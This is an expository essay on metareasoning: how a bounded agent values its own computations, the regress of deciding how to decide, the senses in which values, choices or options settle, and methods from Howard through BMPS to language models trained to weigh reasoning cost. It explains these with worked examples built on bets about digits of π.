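# Valuing one's own computations: regress, convergence and fixed points

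## What does it mean for a valuation to value its own computations?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the outcomes of its choices. In the standard version, the agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and a number to each outcome, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average, called its expected utility. This version assumes that thinking uses no resources. An agent with limited time, memory or computing power must use some of it to work out the answer, so it needs to estimate the value of thinking as well as the value of its options. Making that estimate takes more thinking, which also uses resources. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether this process ever reaches a stable estimate, and whether the agent would choose well if it did.

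The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the standard theory, raised the difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His example was a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The person knows the definition of π, which fixes every digit. Under the theory, people should act on everything that follows from what they know, so this person ought to compute the digit before betting, even if the computing costs more than the prize. Savage thought that wasteful, and asked whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking" or whether that would "entail paradox". In a reply to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the same problem comes up wherever one thing follows from another and somebody has to do work to see it.

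### Knowing a rule without knowing what follows from it

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991), an economics paper with Savage's question as its epigraph, gives the example of a reader who knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference. Every theorem of set theory follows from these, but no reader knows them all. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows everything its knowledge implies. Standard models of knowledge contain this assumption because they represent what an agent knows by the possible worlds it has not ruled out. A truth of arithmetic holds in all possible worlds, so the agent counts as knowing it from the start.

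Lipman adopts the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's solution, which is to allow impossible worlds. Before computing the digit, the person betting on π considers ten states of affairs possible, one for each value of the digit, although nine of them are contradictory. Computing the digit rules out those nine. Thinking then looks much like gathering evidence. The agent spends effort, learns something and revises its probabilities, and it can ask beforehand whether what it learns will be worth the effort. Lipman credits Hacking with the first discussion of this approach.

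One consequence is that an agent's choice can depend on how a problem is presented. Lipman imagines a player choosing from a list of 45,000 strategies, one per row. If the second row beats the first whatever the opponent does, the player will probably notice and avoid the first. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, the player may well choose row one, though the game is logically the same. Lipman takes such first impressions as given, without explaining how they form, and his theory concerns what an agent can do with them.

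Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant make a similar distinction with two characters in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work in agent foundations, the part of AI research that asks what a reasoning agent is in theory. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every button press would lead to in any given game, so he would explore only to find out which game it is. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, cannot store an accurate model of it, and has to think about her own thinking. The standard theory suits Alexei, but the person betting on π is in Emmy's position.

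### A worked example

Suppose an agent can take either a sure payment of 10 or a gamble that pays 30 if a certain remote digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. The agent gives each case a probability of one half. It can also pay 2 to run a computation that reveals the digit.

If the agent acts at once, it does best to take the risky option, which is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 on average. If it computes first, half the time it will find that the risky option pays 30 and take it, and half the time it will find that it pays nothing and take the sure 10. That averages ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20, or 18 after the cost of computing, which is 3 more than acting at once. An agent as described by the standard theory would already know the digit and average the full 20.

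An option is anything the agent could do next, including thinking. A computation is a step of thinking that changes the agent's estimates but not the outside world, and uses time or resources. A valuation is a rule that assigns a number to each option, including computations. Suppose an agent's valuation assigns 10 to a sure payment, 15 to a risky option and 18 to computing first. This valuation values a computation without any paradox. The problem is that the thinking that produced these three numbers was also a computation, and the valuation assigns no number to it.

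If computing cost 6 instead of 2, computing first would be worth 14, and the agent should bet blind. Computing stops being worthwhile at a cost of 5, the amount by which knowing the digit improves the average result. That is far below the costs Savage spoke of, which were greater than the prize. An agent that bets blind for this reason will get nothing half the time, and those bets will look like blunders to anyone who knows the digit. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation costs more than it is worth, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". The philosopher David Thorstad quotes him in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022), and his remedy is to judge the act and the thinking behind it separately.

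### Levels and the regress

In a case this small, working out the 18 takes no time. In general, the agent may be unsure how hard a computation will be, or whether its calculator can do it at all (both are Lipman's examples). Suppose the computation instead costs either 2 or 12 with equal chance. The average cost is 7, so computing first is worth 13, and the agent should bet blind for 15. If it can find out the cost beforehand for a fee of 1, half the time it will learn that the cost is 2 and compute, for 18. Otherwise it will bet blind, for 15. The average is 16.5, or 15.5 after the fee, so the check is worth making. But the agent may also be unsure how much the check will cost.

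These decisions sit on different levels. At level 0 the agent chooses between acts. At level 1 it chooses between ways of choosing an act, such as betting blind or computing first, and at level 2 between ways of choosing among those, such as checking the cost of computing or deciding without checking it. Thorstad applies the same levels to a decision about how much to save for retirement. His problem D0 contains only sums of money, D1 adds procedures for arriving at a sum, and D2 adds ways of picking a procedure. Each step improves on the one before in the same way, so any reason to go from D0 to D1 is also a reason to go on to D2 and D3. The regress is the series of levels that this reasoning generates. Lipman uses it to object to economic models that stop at level 1. He asks why an agent would choose its decision procedure perfectly if it chooses acts imperfectly because doing better is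 costly.

Some infinite regresses are harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines an infinite regress as a series with a first member and no last, in which each member leads to the next. The natural numbers form such a series, and hardly anyone minds, since there is no reason to think that numbers run out. A series of events in which every event has an earlier cause is more worrying, because there is good empirical reason to think that past time is finite. A regress in deliberation is like the series of events if the agent must finish every level before it can act, because it then never acts. It is more like the numbers if the levels only describe the agent's situation from outside. Lipman interprets the levels this way, so the economist who models the agent goes through the series and the agent does not. Thorstad fairly replies that the richer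 the description gets, the less it resembles any problem that a limited agent faces. The effort needed to solve the problem rises fast with each level, and the benefit of the added detail soon dwindles.

"Self-evaluating value function" is not a settled term, though it would be a natural name for a valuation that covers its own computations. Researchers write instead about the regress problem, as Thorstad does, or about deciding how to decide. In the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide*, Holly Smith (1991) asked whether there is a regress problem at all. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that people in daily life do stop at some finite level, and that we need an explanation of what makes stopping rational. In psychology, Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group argued that an agent that tries to optimise under constraints falls into a regress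 over how much information to consider. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, replied that the quick rules of thumb they recommend can also lead, in certain cases, to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

### Three ways of settling

A fixed point is something that an operation leaves unchanged, as doubling leaves zero unchanged. Here the operation is self-evaluation, which adds the next level to the agent's valuation or to its list of options. The process has settled when adding a level makes no difference, which can mean that the values, the choices or the options stay the same.

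The values converge if the numbers the agent assigns to an option approach a limit as one adds levels. Trammell (2021) gives such a result for a person who is unsure which standard of choice is correct, unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Under certain conditions, including that the worth of an act can be measured and not just ranked, the hierarchy converges to definite values for any finite set of acts. It would take a separate argument to show that the levels in the bet on π behave the same way, because they consist of payments for thinking rather than doubts about norms.

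The choices converge if, from some level on, adding levels doesn't change what the agent ends up doing. Thorstad calls proofs of such convergence "convergence theorems" and cites the economist Philippe Mongin for them. Such a theorem identifies a level and an act, and shows that at every higher level the rational option eventually leads the agent to that act.

The options converge if, after some level, further levels add no new ways of thinking to the list. Thorstad calls theories that aim at this "limit models". In the main one, Lipman looks for a fixed point, which is a list of options that already contains every way of thinking about the options on it.

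An answer in one of these senses does not guarantee an answer in the others. If each new level in the original bet adds a fee of 1, which the agent must pay whether it bets blind or computes first, its estimates run 15, 14, 13 and so on for betting blind, and 18, 17, 16 and so on for computing first. Neither sequence has a limit, but computing first stays ahead by 3 at every level, so the choice settles even though the values do not. If instead the two estimates converge on the same number, with one slightly higher at even levels and the other at odd levels, the values settle but the choice keeps switching forever, although it matters less and less.

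A settled choice does not need a complete list of options either. Even full knowledge of the digit brings only 20 on average, so no procedure that costs 2 or more in total can beat the 18 the agent can already get. If every level above the first adds new procedures that cost at least that much, the list grows without end but the choice stays the same. A complete list also does not determine which numbers the agent will assign to its entries.

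### Having a fixed point and deciding well

Even if the list of options can be completed, it may contain no best option. Thorstad treats this as a separate worry, that the agent's problem could have a complete description and yet there could be nothing rational for the agent to do. For example, if an infinite list has options with values of 17, 17½, 17¾ and so on, approaching 18 without reaching it, then for each option there is a better one, and the agent cannot follow an instruction to take the best.

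Where a highest-ranked option exists, it is only the perceived best, the one that the agent's present estimates rank highest. Lipman insists on this and allows that the estimates may be totally inaccurate. Suppose an agent firmly believes, for no good reason, that the digit of π is odd. It values the risky option at 0 and computing first at 8, since it expects to pay 2 and then accept the sure 10 anyway. So it accepts the 10 straight away. If it reviews its valuation in light of the same belief, it gets the same numbers at every level, so the valuation is a fixed point. Experience will not correct the numbers, because the agent neither computes nor bets. By the even odds of the original example, it gives up 8 on average each time.

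An agent can also decide well without a fixed point. One that compares 15 with 18, computes the digit and then acts will average 18, whether or not the levels above would have converged.

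## How can an agent put a value on one computation?

The agent in the first example expects to end up 3 better off if it pays 2 to compute the digit of π before it bets. That 3 is the value of the computation, which is the expected improvement in the final decision from running it, minus its cost. The idea grew out of Ronald Howard's 1966 work on what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) describes how others extended his work to computation. J. E. Matheson applied it to analysis and computation in 1968. In the same year the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it as a way for a chess program to decide which lines of play to examine.

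*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), first presented in 1987, splits the value of a computation into what the agent gains by knowing more about the problem and what it loses by reasoning, such as when a delay harms a patient. Because of these losses, a rough approximation can be worth more than a complete analysis. Horvitz expected time pressure to lead even researchers most committed to formal methods to value heuristics.

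Good called this attitude Type II rationality. It takes into account the time and effort that reasoning requires, while Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of them. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, cite him for the distinction and apply it to the imagined case of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. Ventilation is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold. But calculating that probability exactly means solving 144 subproblems at 12 seconds each, almost half an hour in all, and her heart may stop in the meantime. So the program computes an upper and a lower bound, and the gap between them halves about every 36 seconds. After each stretch of computing, it estimates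 what another stretch would be worth, and it acts as soon as the estimate is zero or less. For instance, if both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, more computing can delay the recommendation but not change it. In trial runs, the program could often have settled the recommendation well before it had the final probability.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its standard form in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. They treated it as a sequence of decisions in which the result of one computation affects whether the next is worth running.

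### Thinking as a series of moves

A Markov decision process models a series of choices. It lists the states an agent can be in, the moves open to it in each state, the probability of each next state and the reward for each move. The states are usually situations in the world, but in a metalevel Markov decision process they are the agent's beliefs, and the moves are computations. Each computation has a negative reward and takes the agent from one belief to another. The agent can also choose to stop. It then takes the act that looks best under its current belief, and its reward is the value it expects from that act.

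The value of holding a belief b is then

V(b) = max{ max over acts a of E[U(a) | b], max over computations c of (E[V(b′) | b, c] − cost(c)) }

The first part inside the braces is the value of stopping. E[U(a) | b] is the expected utility of act a under belief b, and an agent that stops takes the act with the highest expected utility. The second part is the value of continuing to think. Computation c will lead to a new belief b′ that the agent cannot know in advance, so the agent averages V(b′) over the possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracts the cost of c. V(b) is the larger of the two parts. The value of one particular computation is the average V(b′) it leads to, minus its cost and minus the value of stopping now. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop.

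In the bet on π, the agent can have one of three beliefs. V is 30 if the agent knows the digit is even and 10 if it knows the digit is odd. If it doesn't know, V is 18, because computing is worth 18 and stopping is worth only 15.

The reward for stopping is the agent's own estimate. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that this estimate matches the average real payoff if the agent's model is unbiased. An agent that is wrongly certain of the digit, like the earlier one, can solve the equation correctly and still choose badly.

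### Two bits

Now suppose the risky option pays 30 if two unknown bits are equal and 0 if they differ, with all four combinations equally likely. Each bit costs 1 to compute, and the agent can still choose the sure 10.

The simplest way to value a computation is to look one step ahead and ask what the agent would do if it ran the computation and then had to stop. If the agent computes the first bit, the second will still match it half the time, so the risky option is still worth 15. The computation cannot change the agent's choice, so it seems to be worth 0 − 1 = −1. The same is true of the second bit. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore takes the risky option without computing anything, and gets 15 on average. If it computed both bits, it would know whether the risky option would win, and would get 20 on average, or 18 after the cost of 2.

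The equation handles this correctly because the V on its right-hand side includes the option of computing again. One way to solve it is to start with a guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with each result until the result stops changing. The table's first guess is the value of stopping immediately.

| What the agent knows | Starting guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
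| Neither bit | 15 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| One bit | 15 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Both, and they are equal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Both, and they differ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Round 1 is the one-step calculation. It gives the correct value for an agent that knows one bit, since learning the other then brings 20 − 1 = 19, but the wrong value for an agent that knows neither. Round 2 takes into account that an agent that knows neither bit can reach that 19 for another 1. Round 3 changes nothing, so the valuation is a fixed point of the equation. The first bit has a value of 3, all of which comes from being able to learn the second bit afterwards.

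This is an example of a valuation that covers computations and does not change when the agent re-evaluates it. But it is a fixed point across beliefs, and all its computations are on one level.

A penalty for computing also helps to make the solution unique. If an agent's best act is worth 15 and it can also run a computation that carries no penalty and reveals nothing, the equation becomes V = max{15, V}, which every number from 15 upwards satisfies. An agent with a V of 100 would find no inconsistency, and could repeat the computation forever while it waited for the 100. If the penalty is 1, the equation is V = max{15, V − 1}, and the only solution is 15.

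### Looking further than one step

Even so, researchers have often used the one-step calculation because it takes little computation. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, valued each step of a search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general" but still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, when both judged positions by the same formula, and it examined far fewer positions.

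Hay and colleagues prove that an agent relying on the one-step calculation may stop too early but never too late, because whenever that calculation favours computing, the full solution does too. They also prove that stopping is correct if the one-step calculation favours it in every belief state the agent could still reach. The two-bit bet doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that knew one bit would want to learn the other. Callaway and colleagues add that looking one step ahead is enough when each further computation adds less value than the one before, whereas in the two-bit bet the second bit adds more than the first.

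A better approximation, which Hay and colleagues call "blinkered", allows for any number of computations as long as they all concern the same option. It gives the exact answer in the two-bit bet, since both bits concern the risky option. It can still be wrong when the agent would do best to switch between computations about several options. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, instead works out what an option is worth if the agent does no more computing and what it is worth if the agent does an unlimited amount.

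The value of a computation can depend on an option that the computation does not concern. In an example from Hay and colleagues, an agent has three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chances, and the third has a known value. For 0.2 each, the agent can find out what the first and second are worth. If the known option is worth 0, the equation gives 1.05 for checking the first option first and 1.01 for checking the second first. If the known option is worth 1, it gives 1.14 and 1.20, so the agent should start with the second. The agent therefore cannot always find the best computation by scoring each one only on facts about the option it checks and picking the highest score.

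### How long the best policy goes on thinking

An agent that can always run one more computation might never act. Hay and colleagues show that an agent with the best policy will almost surely stop, and that the expected number of computations it runs is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent would do if it learned everything relevant for free before choosing. In the two-bit bet this is 20 − 15 = 5, so the limit is 5 computations, and the agent runs 2.

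The agent can always stop at once, so the best policy must do at least as well as stopping. The gain from thinking can't exceed the value of perfect information, and each computation reduces the payoff by c. If the agent expected to run more than 5 computations in the two-bit bet, it would expect to lose more than 5 for a gain of at most 5, so stopping at once would be better.

The result assumes that payoffs stay within a fixed range and that every computation costs the same positive amount. Hay and colleagues call the fixed cost a simplification. The argument would also work for varying costs, as long as none fell below some positive minimum. Without a minimum, the argument fails, because an agent whose successive computations cost 1, ½, ¼ and so on could compute forever without the total cost exceeding 2.

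The limit applies to the average, and a single run can be much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. A success and a failure, in either order, leave its belief unchanged. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by a suitable amount, the best policy is to continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Each pair of simulations cancels out with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, apparently a slip, which does not affect their argument.) The agent then needs 3.6 simulations on average, but about once in 58 runs it will still be undecided after ten, and no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. In an unlucky run, it may lose more utility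 by simulating than the decision was worth. It was still right to continue at each step, because stopping would not have recovered the utility already lost.

For a simpler choice, Hay and colleagues also limit the actual number of computations. If the agent compares an option with a known success rate to one whose rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 computations, where c is the cost of each one. With a payoff of 1 for success and a cost of 0.01 per simulation, the limit is 22.

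### Tests with learned values

Hay and colleagues also tried estimates of this kind in Go, on a small 9 × 9 board. Their program estimated how much it would learn from simulating each possible next move. It stopped when the highest estimate fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. At 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the same engine using the usual search method.

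Callaway and colleagues designed Bayesian metalevel policy search (BMPS) to work for any metalevel decision process without needing the exact solution. They noticed that the gain from a computation, before costs, normally lies between two numbers that are easier to calculate. The lower number is the gain from running the computation and then stopping, and the upper is the value of perfect information. BMPS estimates the value of a computation by taking a weighted average of these two numbers and a third, the value of knowing everything about the part of the problem that the computation concerns. It then subtracts a multiple of the cost, to allow for later computations. The program learns the weights by trial and error in simulated problems. For the first of the two bits, the lower number is 0 and the upper is 5. With all the weight on the upper number and a cost multiple of 2, the estimate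 is 5 − 2 = 3, which is the exact value.

The first test was about when to stop collecting evidence. An agent predicts which of two outcomes will occur, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It can first collect up to 29 pieces of unreliable evidence, with a fixed deduction from its score for each. BMPS came within 5.19% of the exact solution at every deduction tested. It beat the one-step calculation by 20.3% on average at the deductions where more than one piece of evidence was worth collecting.

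In the second test, the agent chose between two to five options with unknown success rates and could run up to 24 simulations to compare them. In the third, a planning test, the agent picked a route through a branching tree in which every position hid a gain or loss of 1. It could uncover any of these beforehand, for a penalty. The scores are rewards minus the penalties for computing, and in the planning test Callaway and colleagues divided them by the number of steps in the route.

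| How the agent picked its computations | Choosing an option | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.660 | – |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One step ahead | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network (a general-purpose learning method) | 0.58 | – |
| As much computing as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The bottom row shows how far an agent's score can fall when it ignores the penalty for computing. BMPS clearly outscored the one-step calculation in both tests. The blinkered method did slightly better than BMPS at choosing an option, where each simulation gives information about only one option, and worse at planning, where one hidden reward can affect many routes. Callaway and colleagues could compare BMPS with the exact solution only on planning trees of two or three steps, where it reached 98.4% of the best possible score.

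These tests ignore the time it takes to choose a computation, but a fourth test counts it. In an imagined emergency, a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits is 20 times as bad as evacuating one. A single supercomputer can run weather simulations, and each simulation covers one city and takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. BMPS needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose a simulation. To be safe, Callaway and colleagues counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, which left time for at most one fewer simulation. BMPS led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities, whatever the length of a simulation.

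An even spread is not a strong baseline, though, and the time counted against the method excludes the time spent learning the weights. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend the method for problems that recur, so that the training time is shared across many decisions, and where a computation takes far longer to run than to choose.

### Language models that weigh the cost of reasoning

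When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each step takes more tokens, the pieces of words that it produces one at a time. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained models to write long reasoning only where it helps. They scored each chain of reasoning by how much it raised the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. In each of five rounds, the model wrote four chains for every question, and they discarded the chains that scored below the question's average and trained the model on the rest.

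They did this with two models from Meta's Llama family, of 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about science, common sense, school mathematics and logic. They compared it with STaR, which trains a model on its own correct chains regardless of length. The average chain was 23% shorter than with STaR for the smaller model (171 tokens instead of 223) and 32% shorter for the larger (146 instead of 215). The results table doesn't support the abstract's claim of reductions of up to 45% and three models. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1% for the smaller model and from 61.9% to 63.5% for the larger, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to say that the shorter reasoning did no harm. On general-knowledge questions outside the training material, chains were 28% to 36% shorter. Accuracy rose a little for the smaller model and fell from 40.2% to 36.4% for the larger, again with overlapping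 margins of error.

De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether their models had learned when to reason or had only learned to reason less. They called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without any reasoning. The smaller model used half as many tokens on easy questions as on hard ones, whereas under STaR it used a third fewer. The larger model used 36.0% fewer tokens on easy questions, almost the same as the 35.9% under STaR. This is evidence that the smaller model learned to tell when reasoning helps, while the larger one seems only to have learned to reason more briefly.

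The score resembles the value of computation, with two differences. First, it applies to a whole chain, so it avoids the one-step trap. A chain that worked out both bits in the earlier bet would get credit for the pair, even though its first half achieved nothing on its own. But the score can only reward chains that the model happens to write, and if none of the four computes both bits, there is nothing to learn from. Second, the score requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. On a new question, the trained model relies on a habit that tended to score well in training and does not estimate what more reasoning would be worth. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper on applying theories of human metacognition to language models, makes the similar point that the method improves the reasoning a model already does without adding a new part to oversee it.

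*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an explicit judgement in advance. Its model faces several problems in a fixed order, with one strict token budget for all of them. The model first learns to predict, before starting a problem, how much reasoning it will need and whether it is worth attempting. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to divide the budget over the whole series. Using a token on one problem means giving up whatever the model could have done with it on a later one, so the value of a token depends on how much of the budget is left and which problems are still to come. Zhao and colleagues report better scores in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming when budgets are tight, with a relative improvement in mathematics of up to 417% over the best rival method on the same underlying model. So large a ratio is easiest to reach when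 the rival's score is very low.

### The cost of solving the equation

The equation includes a cost for every computation about the bits, but not for finding out which computation is best. This hardly matters with two bits, but the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with more bits. An agent may know that a bit is 0, know that it is 1 or not know it, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible beliefs about two bits (the table needs only four rows because many of them have the same value), 59,049 about ten and nearly 3.5 billion about twenty. In the planning test of Callaway and colleagues, computing the exact solution for trees of more than three steps would have taken well over six hours, and would have saved an agent a few needless looks at hidden rewards. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that even some very simple cases are hard in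 this way.

In 1989, Horvitz and colleagues warned that the overhead of calculating the value of computation could be significant, and suggested doing part of the work in advance, when time is less scarce. BMPS and the language models use this approach, which moves the work earlier but doesn't show that it was worth doing. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, extend the equation to agents that must also learn how their environment works, which makes the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the task and with the number of options. They remark that work on metareasoning usually describes the best solution and neglects how anyone would search for it.

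Sezener goes further and argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none. An agent that already reasons well will reach much the same decision either way, and it will use less computation without metareasoning. A moderate amount of metareasoning can still beat both. In the two-bit bet, computing the first bit is worth 3 to an agent that already knows the computation has that value. If finding out the value takes effort worth more than 3, the agent would do better to bet without computing anything.

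## If the valuing is valued in turn, do the values and the choices settle?

An agent can subtract the cost of working out what a computation is worth, but working out the corrected value costs something as well. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, put this regress into symbols. An agent has to choose a policy π, a complete plan of what to do, and U(π) measures how good the policy is. If thinking is free, the agent picks the policy with the highest U(π). If it has to pay for evaluating policies, it looks instead for the highest value of

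U(π) − C(π)

where C(π) is the cost of evaluating π. Let U′(π) stand for this difference. The agent now has to maximise U′, which is the same kind of problem as maximising U. Solving it has a cost C′(π), which U′ leaves out. Subtracting that cost gives U − C − C′, which costs C″ to maximise, and so on. At each level the agent counts the costs of the levels below, but not the cost of the level it is on.

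Ortega and colleagues object that the series has no end and that each new problem is typically harder than the one below. They conclude that an agent cannot fully grasp its own resources for thinking, and they prefer a model in which something interrupts the agent at a moment it cannot foresee. They offer no proof that each level is harder. If each level instead took less computation than the one below, the total could be finite.

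Economists noticed the problem much earlier. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, credits Sidney Winter with the first allusion to it in work on bounded rationality. Winter wrote in 1975 of an "optimization which takes account of its own cost". John Conlisk covered the regress in his 1996 survey of bounded rationality.

### Adding up the costs

In the bet on π, an agent that knows the digit gets 20 on average, an agent that bets blind gets 15, and computing the digit costs 2. Suppose that choosing this computation costs 2r, choosing how to choose costs 2r², and so on. If r is less than 1, the costs add up to 2/(1 − r). The table shows how much of the 20 is left as the agent counts more levels.

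| Costs counted | r = ½ | r = ¾ | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the digit | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| One level more | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| Two levels more | 16.5 | 15.38 | 14 |
| Three levels more | 16.25 | 14.53 | 12 |
| All levels | 16 | 12 | no limit |

With r = ½, the total cost of all the levels is 4 and the agent keeps 16, more than the 15 it would get by betting without thinking. With r = ¾, the total cost is 8 and the agent keeps only 12, so it would do better not to think, even though the values converge in both cases. Thinking and not thinking give the same result at r = 3/5, where the total cost is 5. If r is 1 or more, the total cost grows without limit as levels are added.

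An agent that stops counting levels early could misjudge whether thinking is worthwhile. With r = ¾, thinking looks worthwhile if the agent counts two levels above the computation, but not if it counts three.

The agent would not discover the mistake by comparing its options along the way either. Once it has used up 6 on all the levels above the computation, it can compute the digit and end up with 12 or bet blind and end up with 9, so computing is still better by 3. Only an agent that never began the valuation gets 15, and it would have to know, without working it out, that beginning was a bad idea.

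### How hard it is to choose a computation

These figures are invented. In practice, r depends on how hard it is to choose a computation compared with running it. In the tornado test by Callaway and colleagues, choosing a simulation took milliseconds and running it took at least a quarter of an hour, so r was tiny. But their program only estimated the value of each simulation. Finding the best possible choice can take far more computation, as Conitzer and Sandholm show for three kinds of problem.

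In the first example, a newspaper company receives the next day's orders from three cities at midnight and needs delivery routes by 5 am. A program can improve on the default routes for each city, and the company knows exactly how much it will save for each hour of computing. In five hours it can save at most 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on one city and two on another. In six hours it could save 4 by spending all six on the third city. The company therefore can't find the best plan for six hours by taking the best plan for five and adding an hour.

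Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing up computing time in this way is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case. They show that the company's task is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The task becomes easy if every extra hour on a city saves less than the hour before. This condition often fails at the start, because many programs need time to set up before they improve anything. The proof also doesn't rule out a method that is fast whenever the numbers involved are small.

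Uncertainty about what a computation will reveal brings further difficulties. In another of their examples, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig at all. It has 5 units of time for tests. Testing for gold takes 2 units, silver 3 and copper 2. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. Choosing the first test in problems like this is NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems), even if each site allows only one test with two possible results.

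This problem is hard to solve exactly, but the robot would gain little by doing so. With the payoffs that Conitzer and Sandholm give, the best plan is worth about 2.28, while the best plan that starts with copper is worth 2.25 and the best that starts with gold is worth 2.23. Without any test, the robot would dig for silver and get 1.5 on average. Nearly all of the gain comes from testing at all, rather than from choosing the right first test.

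In their hardest problem, the agent must find out what situation it is in. A robot comes to a gap in the floor, which may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It wants to climb down a staircase or jump over a hole, but the wrong move will destroy it. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, since a gap there can only be a staircase. If it has time for two, it should instead first drop something into the gap and listen for it to land. As with the two bits earlier, the value of a test depends on what the robot can do afterwards, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that planning such tests is PSPACE-hard in general, and computer scientists believe this makes it even harder than the NP-complete problems.

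These proofs concern the worst cases, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they do not intend them as an argument against metareasoning. Their agents have a fixed amount of time, whereas the agent in the bet on π pays for each computation. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open both the case with payment and how to design algorithms that would control the metareasoning itself.

### Deciding when to stop a planning program

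The computer scientist Christopher Lin and his co-authors, including Horvitz, present a more encouraging theorem in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015). (He is not the Lin who wrote about the regress problem in philosophy.) One example is a Mars rover that has to plan its route while a sandstorm approaches. More planning leads to a better route, but it uses power and gives the storm time to get closer.

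Lin treats the choice between planning and moving as a metalevel decision process, in which each state combines the rover's situation with the internal state of its planning program. At every step, the rover can run the program a little longer or make the move it currently recommends. Lin proves that finding the best policy for this process takes at most polynomially longer than running the planning program to the end. For example, if planning takes n steps, deciding when to plan might take n² steps, but not 2ⁿ.

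This is compatible with Conitzer and Sandholm's results. The rover has only one program and decides only whether to continue it, while their agents choose among many computations and can combine them in many ways. The planning program may also be very slow, so a method that takes polynomially longer than the program may still be slow.

Lin nevertheless calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", partly because the method in the proof runs the planning program to the end, records every state along the way, and only then works out when it would have been best to stop. By then the rover has a finished plan, and the storm may have arrived. The proof does not rule out a better method, but without further assumptions about the program, Lin sees no way to show that a full run is unnecessary. The method also assumes the agent knows in advance how the program will proceed. An agent that doesn't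 know this has to learn it, which makes the problem even harder.

His remaining reason is the regress. Metareasoning takes enough time that the agent must divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which is a new problem one level up. Lin expects a series of such problems, each taking more computation than the last. With the method in his proof, r cannot be less than 1, because each level includes a complete run of the level below. If planning took a thousand steps and each level took the square of the time below it, the next level would take a million steps and the one after a trillion.

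### Using estimates instead

Lin therefore turns to estimates. His planning program keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each move, lowers these bounds as it runs, and recommends the move with the lowest bound. To value another round of planning, the agent assumes that each bound will fall by no more than it did in the last round. It estimates how likely the new round is to change the recommended move and how much the change would reduce the expected cost. As in the one-step calculation, it also assumes that it will never plan again afterwards. The time needed for this estimate grows only in proportion to the number of available moves.

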